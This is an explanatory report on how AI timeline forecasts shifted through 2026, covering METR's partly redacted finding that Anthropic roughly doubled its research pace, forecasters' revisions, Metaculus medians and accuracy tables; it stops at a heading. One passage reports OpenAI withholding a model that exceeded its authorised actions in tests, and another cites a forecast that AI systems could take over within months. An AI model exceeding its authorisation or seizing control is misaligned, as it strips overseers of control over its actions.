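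The result depends heavily on the exponent for staff speed. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, respectively. Anthropic thought doubling the pace of progress would require a roughly 40-fold gain in staff productivity, about ten times the gain staff reported, while Greenblatt's formula requires only a 5.3-fold gain. To match Anthropic's estimate, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, below even Greenblatt's low value. Anthropic may have used a more pessimistic model, or it may not have meant the poll's "four times" literally.

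The amount of code engineers produce does not settle the question either, because the productivity gain it implies depends on how their work has changed. Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR (2026) worked out what the figure could imply for researchers. In one scenario, extra code is worth little without matching progress on other research tasks. AI would then have to speed up coding at least 23-fold to explain the extra code, and the time saved would make researchers 2.75 times as productive. In another, coding has sped up much less, but researchers now spend nearly all their time on it because code substitutes well for their other work.

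### Wiblin's revision in July

Wiblin recorded his assessment on 3 July, about three weeks after the release of Mythos 5. He brought his AGI forecast forward by about one year because of everything he had learned in 2026, and thought this was fairly typical of the people he read. He gave five reasons:

- Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected.
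- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its work.
- Mythos Preview had brought new abilities about three months ahead of schedule.
- Longer thinking had turned out to cost less than he had believed.

He had expected the impressive growth of METR's time horizons, so it did not change his forecast. He was unsure what to make of an OpenAI model's original result in mathematics. AI's continued difficulty with messy work was a reason to forecast later dates.

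He did not divide the year among the five reasons. If the effects add up, the three months from Mythos Preview make up a quarter of the total change. He had found the Mythos Preview chart the most shocking in the release documents, because a lasting change of that size would have meant AGI arriving twice as fast. After Mythos 5, he treated the jump as a limited gain that might recur when companies trained new, larger models.

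He brought forward his forecasts for fully automated AI research by about a year. In January, he would have been shocked to see it in 2027 and thought 2028 imaginable. By July, he would have been shocked to see it in 2026, but thought 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. He still saw a real chance that progress would be much slower and last into the mid-2030s.

### Changes of level and changes of rate

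People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview showed a one-time jump in AI ability or a faster rate of progress. After a one-time jump, AI would be ahead of schedule but improve at its old pace, whereas a faster rate would keep putting it further ahead.

Suppose a milestone is D points away on an index that rises r points a year, so the wait is D/r years. A jump of J points shortens the wait by J/r years, however distant the milestone is. Multiplying the rate by m instead shortens it by (D/r) × (1 − 1/m) years, which grows with the original wait.

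This table compares a jump worth three months with two increases in the rate.

| Original wait | Three-month jump | Rate 25% higher | Rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months sooner | 2.4 months sooner | 6 months sooner |
| 5 years | 3 months sooner | 1 year sooner | 2.5 years sooner |
| 10 years | 3 months sooner | 2 years sooner | 5 years sooner |

The jump matters slightly more than a 25% increase in the rate of progress when a milestone is one year away, but only an eighth as much as that increase when the milestone is ten years away. Which explanation of Mythos Preview was right therefore mattered far more for a forecast of AGI in 2036 than for one in 2027.

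Greenblatt's reasoning about the fourfold claim shows that very fast research does not always mean a change of rate. If AI were already making staff four times as fast, he would mainly conclude that it was much closer to the milestones than he had thought. He would bring one median forward by 2.7 years and the other by 2.5. These shifts are nearly equal, as expected from a change of level. A change of rate would divide both waits by the same number, which would move the more distant milestone further.

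Repeated jumps can raise the average rate of progress. Wiblin expects companies to train a new largest model every year or two. If one arrived every 18 months and each brought a jump worth three months of progress, companies would make 21 months' progress in 18, an increase of about 17%. Anthropic's trend had shown no comparable jump in the previous two years, so a second one would be a good reason to forecast a somewhat faster average pace.

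A jump can also be temporary. If Anthropic trained a very large model earlier than its usual growth in computation implied, the next increase in size might take longer, and Anthropic's models would return to the old trend. In that case, Mythos Preview's abilities would have arrived a few months early without changing the date of a milestone ten years away.

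## Anthropic's unreleased models: what public releases did not show

Outsiders could judge Anthropic's progress only by the models it had released, and its June release looked like a return to ordinary progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until autumn 2025. METR's evaluators had seen scores for three unreleased Anthropic models. Several well-known forecasters then moved their forecasts of transformative AI to much earlier dates.

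### METR's access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its internal models, figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and records of its training compute. METR also saw staff surveys, headcounts, counts of merged code, and documents about research AI had done on its own. METR's staff held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met with them often, according to the METR passages quoted on thezvi. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

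In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

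Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

Readers therefore have to decide how much to trust METR. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding more convincing than if it had confirmed what they already believed. METR depends on AI companies for access, which might make it reluctant to embarrass them, but on the same day it published a review criticising Anthropic's account of its progress.

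### The estimates

METR compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress before October 2025. Its main public evidence is the models' AECI scores.

| Quantity | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast | 95% interval 1.5 to 2.8; from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times as fast | Two possible explanations, discussed below |
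| Overall judgement of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times as fast | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | Substantial |

The first row comes from fitting lines to test scores. The third is a judgement by METR's staff, who also considered the redacted evidence. The opening of METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposts in German, attributes the figure of two to most, but not all, of the staff on the project.

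METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs were still getting bigger, but the old trend already reflected growth at the usual rate, so training computation could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computation or new algorithmic ideas. It found no significant obstacle, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detail.

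### How three models changed the picture

METR calls the unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk and gives career advice, describes all three as better than any model the public has seen.

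Mowshowitz had doubted that Mythos Preview was a single step followed by progress at the old rate, but he considered this a valid reading of the public models. Such a step could explain only part of METR's result. Anthropic had estimated that Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the company's old trend. If nothing else changed, Anthropic would have made 17 months' worth of progress in the year to October 2026, an average of 1.4 times the old pace. METR's figure of 1.9 times implies about 23 months' worth, about six months more than the step would explain.

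If there had been only one step, the average pace since October 2025 should have fallen as later models came out, because the same five-month gain would be spread over a longer period. The average would have been about 1.6 times the old pace after nine months and 1.4 times after twelve. Instead, the estimate rose from the 1.7 reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it added data from models that Anthropic had not yet released.

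The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a fitted slope is not quite the same as an average, so the new scores alone do not rule out a single step. But a single step predicts that the new scores would lower the estimate, and they raised it.

80,000 Hours considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Ord, whose work on the cost of reasoning models had suggested later dates, argued that Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run, which would usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he thought the scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

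Ord's and METR's estimates are closer than they sound. Subtracting five months for the step from METR's 23 months of progress in a year leaves 18, or 1.5 times the old pace, which is close to Ord's 1.4. Ord's reading is that there was a step and progress also sped up. The difference between the estimates still matters to forecasters, because a milestone four years away at the old pace would be 2.9 years away at 1.4 times that pace and 2.1 years away at 1.9 times.

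Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores it left in. METR did say that the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. Shlegeris may be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check. METR's finding about training computation is also some evidence against Ord's explanation, though a company could increase its total computation steadily and still put an unusually large share into one model.

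#### The delay before release

If Anthropic releases every model three months after finishing it, the public sees the same curve three months late, so the delay alone does not hide an acceleration. But it does make the latest year look slower. Suppose a company doubles its pace at the start of October. Releases over the next twelve months would reflect three months of work at the old pace and nine at the new one, for an average of 1.75 times the old pace rather than 2.

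A growing delay distorts the curve for longer. If the delay increases from two months to four during a year, that year's releases reflect only ten months of internal progress. A company working at twice its old pace would then appear to be working about 1.7 times as fast. Model 2 had been finished for about three months when METR's visit ended, while staff had been using Mythos Preview for only a few weeks before its announcement. Those two cases are too few to establish that Anthropic's delays are growing, but forecasters should watch for longer delays.

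Adding internal models to a chart can make progress look faster than it was if the chart dates old models by their release and new ones by the end of their training. The chart has to date every model by the same event.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Anthropic's researchers still direct the research. They told METR that AI was speeding it up mainly by assisting people, although they saw early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. 80,000 Hours reports that one researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

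The timing partly supports the idea that AI caused the speed-up, which seems to have begun around October 2025, when Claude was becoming able to program for hours without help. But research usually takes months to improve a finished model, so AI assistance that became useful that autumn could hardly have changed the scores immediately. METR therefore thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. 80,000 Hours says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

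If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI provides the remaining 0.8. As a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt's April formula, AI would have to make Anthropic's staff about 4.2 times as fast to raise overall progress to 1.8 times its old pace. Greenblatt thought then that a fourfold gain was very unlikely and guessed about 1.55. METR's estimate does not show that he was wrong about April, because Anthropic's models had improved a great deal by October.

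Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the twelvefold gain were real, overall progress would be almost three times as fast as before under Greenblatt's formula, which is the top of the range METR considers plausible.

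METR calls the polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's output does not carry over to the whole company. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also cited its earlier research on how badly people judge such effects. The polls are therefore a poor reason to prefer three to two. If staff exaggerate about as much as they did before, the polls suggest that they find each new model more useful than the last.

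### Why the estimate could be wrong

METR's ratio depends on the old pace as much as on the new one. If Anthropic had been progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. If the old pace were a quarter faster, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5, even with the same recent scores.

This is a serious possibility because the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when every company's models are included. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, in which case some of its progress was catching up with competitors. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic look weaker than it is. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on it but was convinced by it.

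METR examined only one company, and Epoch AI's public index gives little evidence that the whole industry had doubled its pace. The top score on the index, which leaves out unreleased models, had kept rising at about 14 points a year.

The AECI consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check. METR is less certain about broader and less clearly specified tasks, so its estimate of two is weak evidence of how quickly models are learning to run a café or manage a long office project.

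The index can also miss improvements. According to 80,000 Hours, METR observed that growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades. METR thinks its estimate could be too low for this reason, and because some growth rates had risen further shortly before it finished.

Revenue growth has also sped up, but this is only partly independent confirmation, because some of the speedup comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes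 a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company grows any faster.

In September, Ramez Naam had argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that no such explosion was visible. He read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. OpenAI has since estimated that its agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, which weakens that part of his case. But a doubled pace of progress is much less than an explosion, in which each improvement would make the next come sooner. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration but has not shown that an explosion is under way. Naam could have been right about what outsiders could see while Anthropic was already progressing twice as fast.

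### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to improve its security and monitor its AI development more closely.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

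These measurements are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. But readers were told only that the figure was below two, so they could not tell whether it was 1.97 or 1.2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but held that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

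McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to 80,000 Hours, the company acknowledges in its latest filing for the sale that it has now crossed the threshold, judging by its present pace and what it expects from its next models. A company about to sell shares may want to appear to be progressing quickly, but it can face legal trouble for misleading investors in such a filing, so the statement deserves more weight than an enthusiastic post on social media.

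### The November revisions

Lifland made the clearest revision. His median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) had been about 2030. After METR's report it was 2027.

A doubled pace alone cannot account for a change that large. In November 2026, a milestone expected during 2030 was about three to four years away, so doubling the pace would halve the wait and move the date to 2028. The date might move even less, because Lifland's earlier forecast already allowed for AI to speed up research as it improved. To reach 2027, he must also expect the pace to keep rising, or think the milestone requires less progress than he previously thought.

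This makes METR's search for obstacles as important to the revision as its estimate of the current pace. If Anthropic runs short of computation for experiments, or good ideas become harder to find, the pace could stay at two or fall back. METR found no sign that this would happen in the coming year but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual obstacles. Much of the move from 2028 to 2027 therefore depends on the part of the report that outsiders are least able to check.

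Kokotajlo's forecast had less room to shorten, since in August he already expected an Automated Coder in late 2027. He now wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". According to thezvi, he had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that followed. A forecaster should change his mind a lot after seeing something he thought so unlikely, provided the measurement is right.

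The AI Futures forecasters also calculated that, if METR was correct, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. In April they had judged events to be moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, but that comparison used a different measure. The scenario describes a speedup in a company's research and the later effects on governments and the wider world. METR's finding bears directly only on the research speedup, so it does not mean that everything in the scenario is now happening early.

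Greenblatt admitted that he had been seriously wrong. He had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but said METR's report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than people at nearly everything. Shlegeris estimated a chance of about one in three that AI companies would build it within a year.

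Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave three days of talks about the situation and discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Patel also moved his forecasts earlier.

These forecasts are not independent, because the AI Futures group named METR's report as the biggest single source of its revision and Greenblatt was reacting to the same report. If METR has misjudged the old pace or the redacted evidence, most of the revisions are too large. The forecasts also concern different events. An SAR, superintelligence and a takeover could be months or years apart, and a forecaster can expect an SAR in 2027 while giving a takeover only a small chance.

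### Whether forecasters should have moved sooner

Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast. He thought much of what METR found had been visible for months, and asked whether people had really needed a few METR staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. This held under every economic model he tried, assuming the new code was as good as the old. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under human supervision, up from almost none at the start of the year. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the Haiku card later put it at 1.7 times.

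Each piece of evidence had a weakness. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and the June scores had shown Anthropic returning to its old pace. The later figures came from a company that was selling its models and preparing to sell its shares. When METR reported 1.9, a forecaster who had accepted the 1.7 in the Haiku card had little reason to revise, but one who had discounted it as a company's claim had good reason to, because outsiders had now checked the data. The second forecaster should still have revised partway by September, because even a doubtful figure of 1.5 is more likely to appear when progress has sped up than when it has not.

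Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without any deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

His caution fits METR's uncertainty better than a firm date does. Suppose a milestone needs three years of progress at the old pace, and the new pace stays constant from November 2026. At METR's low figure of 1.3 times the old pace, the milestone would arrive in about 28 months, in March 2029. At its high figure of 3 times, it would arrive in 12 months, in November 2027. Further acceleration would bring both dates forward, and an unexpected obstacle would push them back.

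Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude does. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This agrees with the new AI Futures dates, but the trend covers only a few months. The last parts of research may also be harder to automate than the first, especially choosing which ideas deserve an expensive experiment.

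### What a withheld model can reveal

Anthropic's three models changed forecasts because METR saw their scores. A model that a company withholds without publishing any measurements is much harder to interpret.

In late September that year, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

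The decision showed that OpenAI had a newer model than the public could use, so the lack of a launch in October would not mean its research had stalled. Anyone measuring progress by release dates would have missed work that OpenAI had finished.

OpenAI's decision did not reveal how capable the model was. An agent can exceed its instructions because it is skilled enough to find ways around them, or because it was trained to pursue a goal too persistently. The second could happen in a model barely better than its predecessor, so the decision is strong evidence about the model's reliability but only weak evidence that AGI will arrive earlier.

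Companies also withhold models for commercial reasons. A model may cost too much to run or perform worse than expected, or the company may want to use its chips for something else. Forecasters who treat every unreleased model as a breakthrough would therefore count some failures as progress. But when companies withhold models because of the danger they pose, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, public releases are most likely to lag behind actual capabilities just when those capabilities have jumped.

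The effect on a forecast also depends on the milestone. An SAR counts as soon as it exists inside a laboratory, so withholding a model from release does not delay an SAR unless the company also stops using the model for research. Withholding a model can delay transformative AI, however, because transformative AI has to change the economy, and a model mostly can't do that if nobody outside the company can use it.

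## How far published forecasts moved, and how accurate they were

Most published forecasts moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. Three series go back far enough to compare. Metaculus keeps a running median of its users' estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists dated medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events).

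In the AI Futures rows, the first date is Kokotajlo's and the second is Lifland's.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | December 2026 |
| December 2024 | Metaculus | First general AI | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | First general AI | April 2030 |
| April 2025 | AI Futures | TED-AI | 2028; 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AI Futures | TED-AI | end of 2029; 2033 |
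| October 2025 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | October 2027 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | First general AI | June 2033 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures | Automated Coder | late 2029; 2032 |
| January 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI | November 2033 |
| January 2026 | AI Futures | TED-AI | December 2030; January 2035 |
| March 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI | September 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI Futures | Automated Coder | mid-2028; mid-2030 |
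| April–May 2026 | Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Institute's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| August 2026 | AI Futures | Automated Coder, at the fastest feasible pace | November 2027; January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

### The two Metaculus questions

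Metaculus has two AGI questions with very different tests. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to pass a text-only Turing test, correctly answer 90% of a set of tricky questions about what pronouns refer to, do as well as a good student on the maths section of the SAT, and learn to explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

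The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. According to a copy of its criteria, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, with judges who deliberately ask difficult questions. It must also do well on a broad exam and on programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The forecast date therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, though an AI could transform office work without controlling a robot.

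The forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by ten months between December 2024 and October 2025, remaining about two years away. This could have happened without any disappointing news. If a forecaster thinks a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, their median date stays the same distance away for as long as the milestone hasn't arrived.

Metaculus's forecast date for the first general AI moved by more months than passed between readings. By February 2025 the date was April 2030, about 21 months earlier than the forecast in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. By January 2026 it was November 2033, 22 months later than the December 2024 forecast and 43 months later than the February 2025 one. Longterm Wiki's copy of the question shows that it had moved earlier again, to September 2032, by mid-March 2026, after the two Claude Opus releases.

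None of these moves is large compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In October 2025, the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045. The group also grew from 1,437 forecasters to about 1,800 in the ten months to October, so some of the movement may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds.

### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

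The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates because the institute defines AGI more strictly. Its definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AGI must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

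The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The 2050 median assumes they will, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is only 40% (80% of 50%). The experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, which makes the unconditional chance by then 60%. If the probability rises steadily between the two dates, the unconditional median would fall around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines median answers to separate questions, but removing the condition would make the median several years later.

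The question also asks panelists to predict their colleagues' opinions. Results of this kind are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after the blogger titotal and others found an error involving a similar question. A commenter under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for the revision.

Experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of their forecasts fell far short of company leaders' predictions.

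### A correction worth several years

The largest published revision to later dates came in December 2025, mostly because the forecasters had rebuilt the mathematical model behind their dates, not because of new AI models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions on one milestone, a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more demanding than an Automated Coder. With Lifland's median assumptions, the old version predicted this milestone for January 2027 and the new one for December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

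| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches the milestone | about 2 years |
| Revised assumptions, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments now limits research | about 1 year |

The first row includes the correction that Wiblin describes. The old model implicitly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find. Under that assumption, if AI permanently doubled the amount of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

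Suppose, as a simplified example, that software efficiency doubles every year because the amount of research also doubles every year, and that each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard. AI then makes all researchers twice as productive. On the old assumption, efficiency after t years is 4^t times its starting level, or 64 times after three years. With the growing difficulty included, it is 2^(t+1) − 1 times, or 15 times after three years, compared with 8 times without AI. That lead is nearly one doubling, and it never exceeds one. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep increasing researchers' productivity.

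The rest of the first row concerns how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The old version assumed that an AI halfway to the milestone would provide half of the eventual speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, the halfway AI would make it three times as fast. The new version gives much smaller speed-ups along the way. About half of that difference came from a bug in the old version, and the rest came from the forecasters' choice of method.

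Wiblin attributes one to two years of the revision to the missing difficulty. That fits the first row's two years, which also include the lower speed-ups along the way. 一色 (2026) told Japanese readers that the new model's dates were later because of physical limits such as power shortages and data centre delays, but computing power and staff explain perhaps two of the five years.

New evidence moved the forecast much less. The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland had assumed, which added about 0.6 years to the forecast. The AI Futures Project says that changes to the model moved its forecasts more than new evidence did.

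Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. In April 2025 his models predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected the models left something out. He has since said he is glad he made this adjustment.

Other modeling choices matter as much as the correction. Kokotajlo expected each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last. When he instead assumed a constant doubling time and changed nothing else, his model's date for the Automated Coder slipped by five years, to 2034. No single release has moved either forecaster's published median by that much.

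#### Other revisions

The reasons the two forecasters recorded for their other 2025 revisions also involve arguments more than model launches. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July because of corrections to the old forecasting model and a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In August, Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt. GPT-5 had prompted Greenblatt's own revision but was not its main cause.

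Evidence from new models mattered more in 2026, when the measured trend got steeper in April and METR reported on Anthropic in November. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would move his forecast to earlier dates if benchmarks kept improving at their current pace, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. At the time, he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The April revision is easier to trust because he had named this kind of evidence in advance.

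The August revision was small and came mostly from new methods. In the method that Lifland and colleagues prefer, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He expected this gain to double every five months and thought an Automated Coder would make programmers 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple version of the method predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

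This method's agreement with the other two is less impressive than it looks, because the starting numbers were largely guesses. The forecasters admit they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple version's results before he set his inputs.

Newspapers made the revisions look larger than they were. *AI 2027* used the mode, the year its writers considered most likely. The median is later than the mode when a forecast includes a substantial chance of very late arrival. The AI Futures Project says the Guardian and several others compared the old mode with the new model's median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved two or three years, from 2028 when the scenario came out to December 2030 as of January 2026.

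### Why forecasts moved in opposite directions

Forecasts disagree partly because they are for different milestones, even when the same person makes them. In December 2025 Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his model's estimate, because he worried about unknown errors and a shortage of training data. But he put TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model's estimate, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, which he thought would speed up the later stages.

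In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the gap between two similar-sounding milestones was much larger, at 69 years. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

A forecast's condition can also change without anyone noticing. Until August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters had not agreed whether to allow for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. They then decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced at the fastest technically feasible pace. Anyone who had allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI. The condition matters more when governments and companies are seriously discussing a slowdown, because the conditional date then differs more from the date the forecaster expects.

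Experts and superforecasters also raised their forecasts more than the public did. The institute asked its panel in summer 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed.

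AI Futures and Metaculus had moved to later dates for part of that period. The panel answered this question only at the beginning and end of the period, so the survey could not show whether its members had become more pessimistic during the autumn. The averages also hide disagreement, since 15% of all participants raised their answer by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one.

### Forecasts beside outcomes

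Most forecasts that can already be checked underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of actual progress. The table combines his results with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
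| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, 2026 | Experts: 14%; Todd: 23% | 33% or 53% by about the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
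| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives GPT-5.2's LiveCodeBench score as 33%, while Todd gives it as 53%. Both scores are far above the two forecasts. But a commenter on the institute's post noted that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, solving two or three more or fewer could make the difference between a small forecasting error and a large one.

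The time horizon forecasts went out of date almost at once. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half, and both expert groups expected it to rise to about three and a half hours by December. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate for Mythos Preview that already showed most of that increase. Todd considers his own forecast of six hours on track. But if the horizon kept doubling every four months from April, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year, and his forecast would also be much too low.

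### Who was too slow and who was too fast

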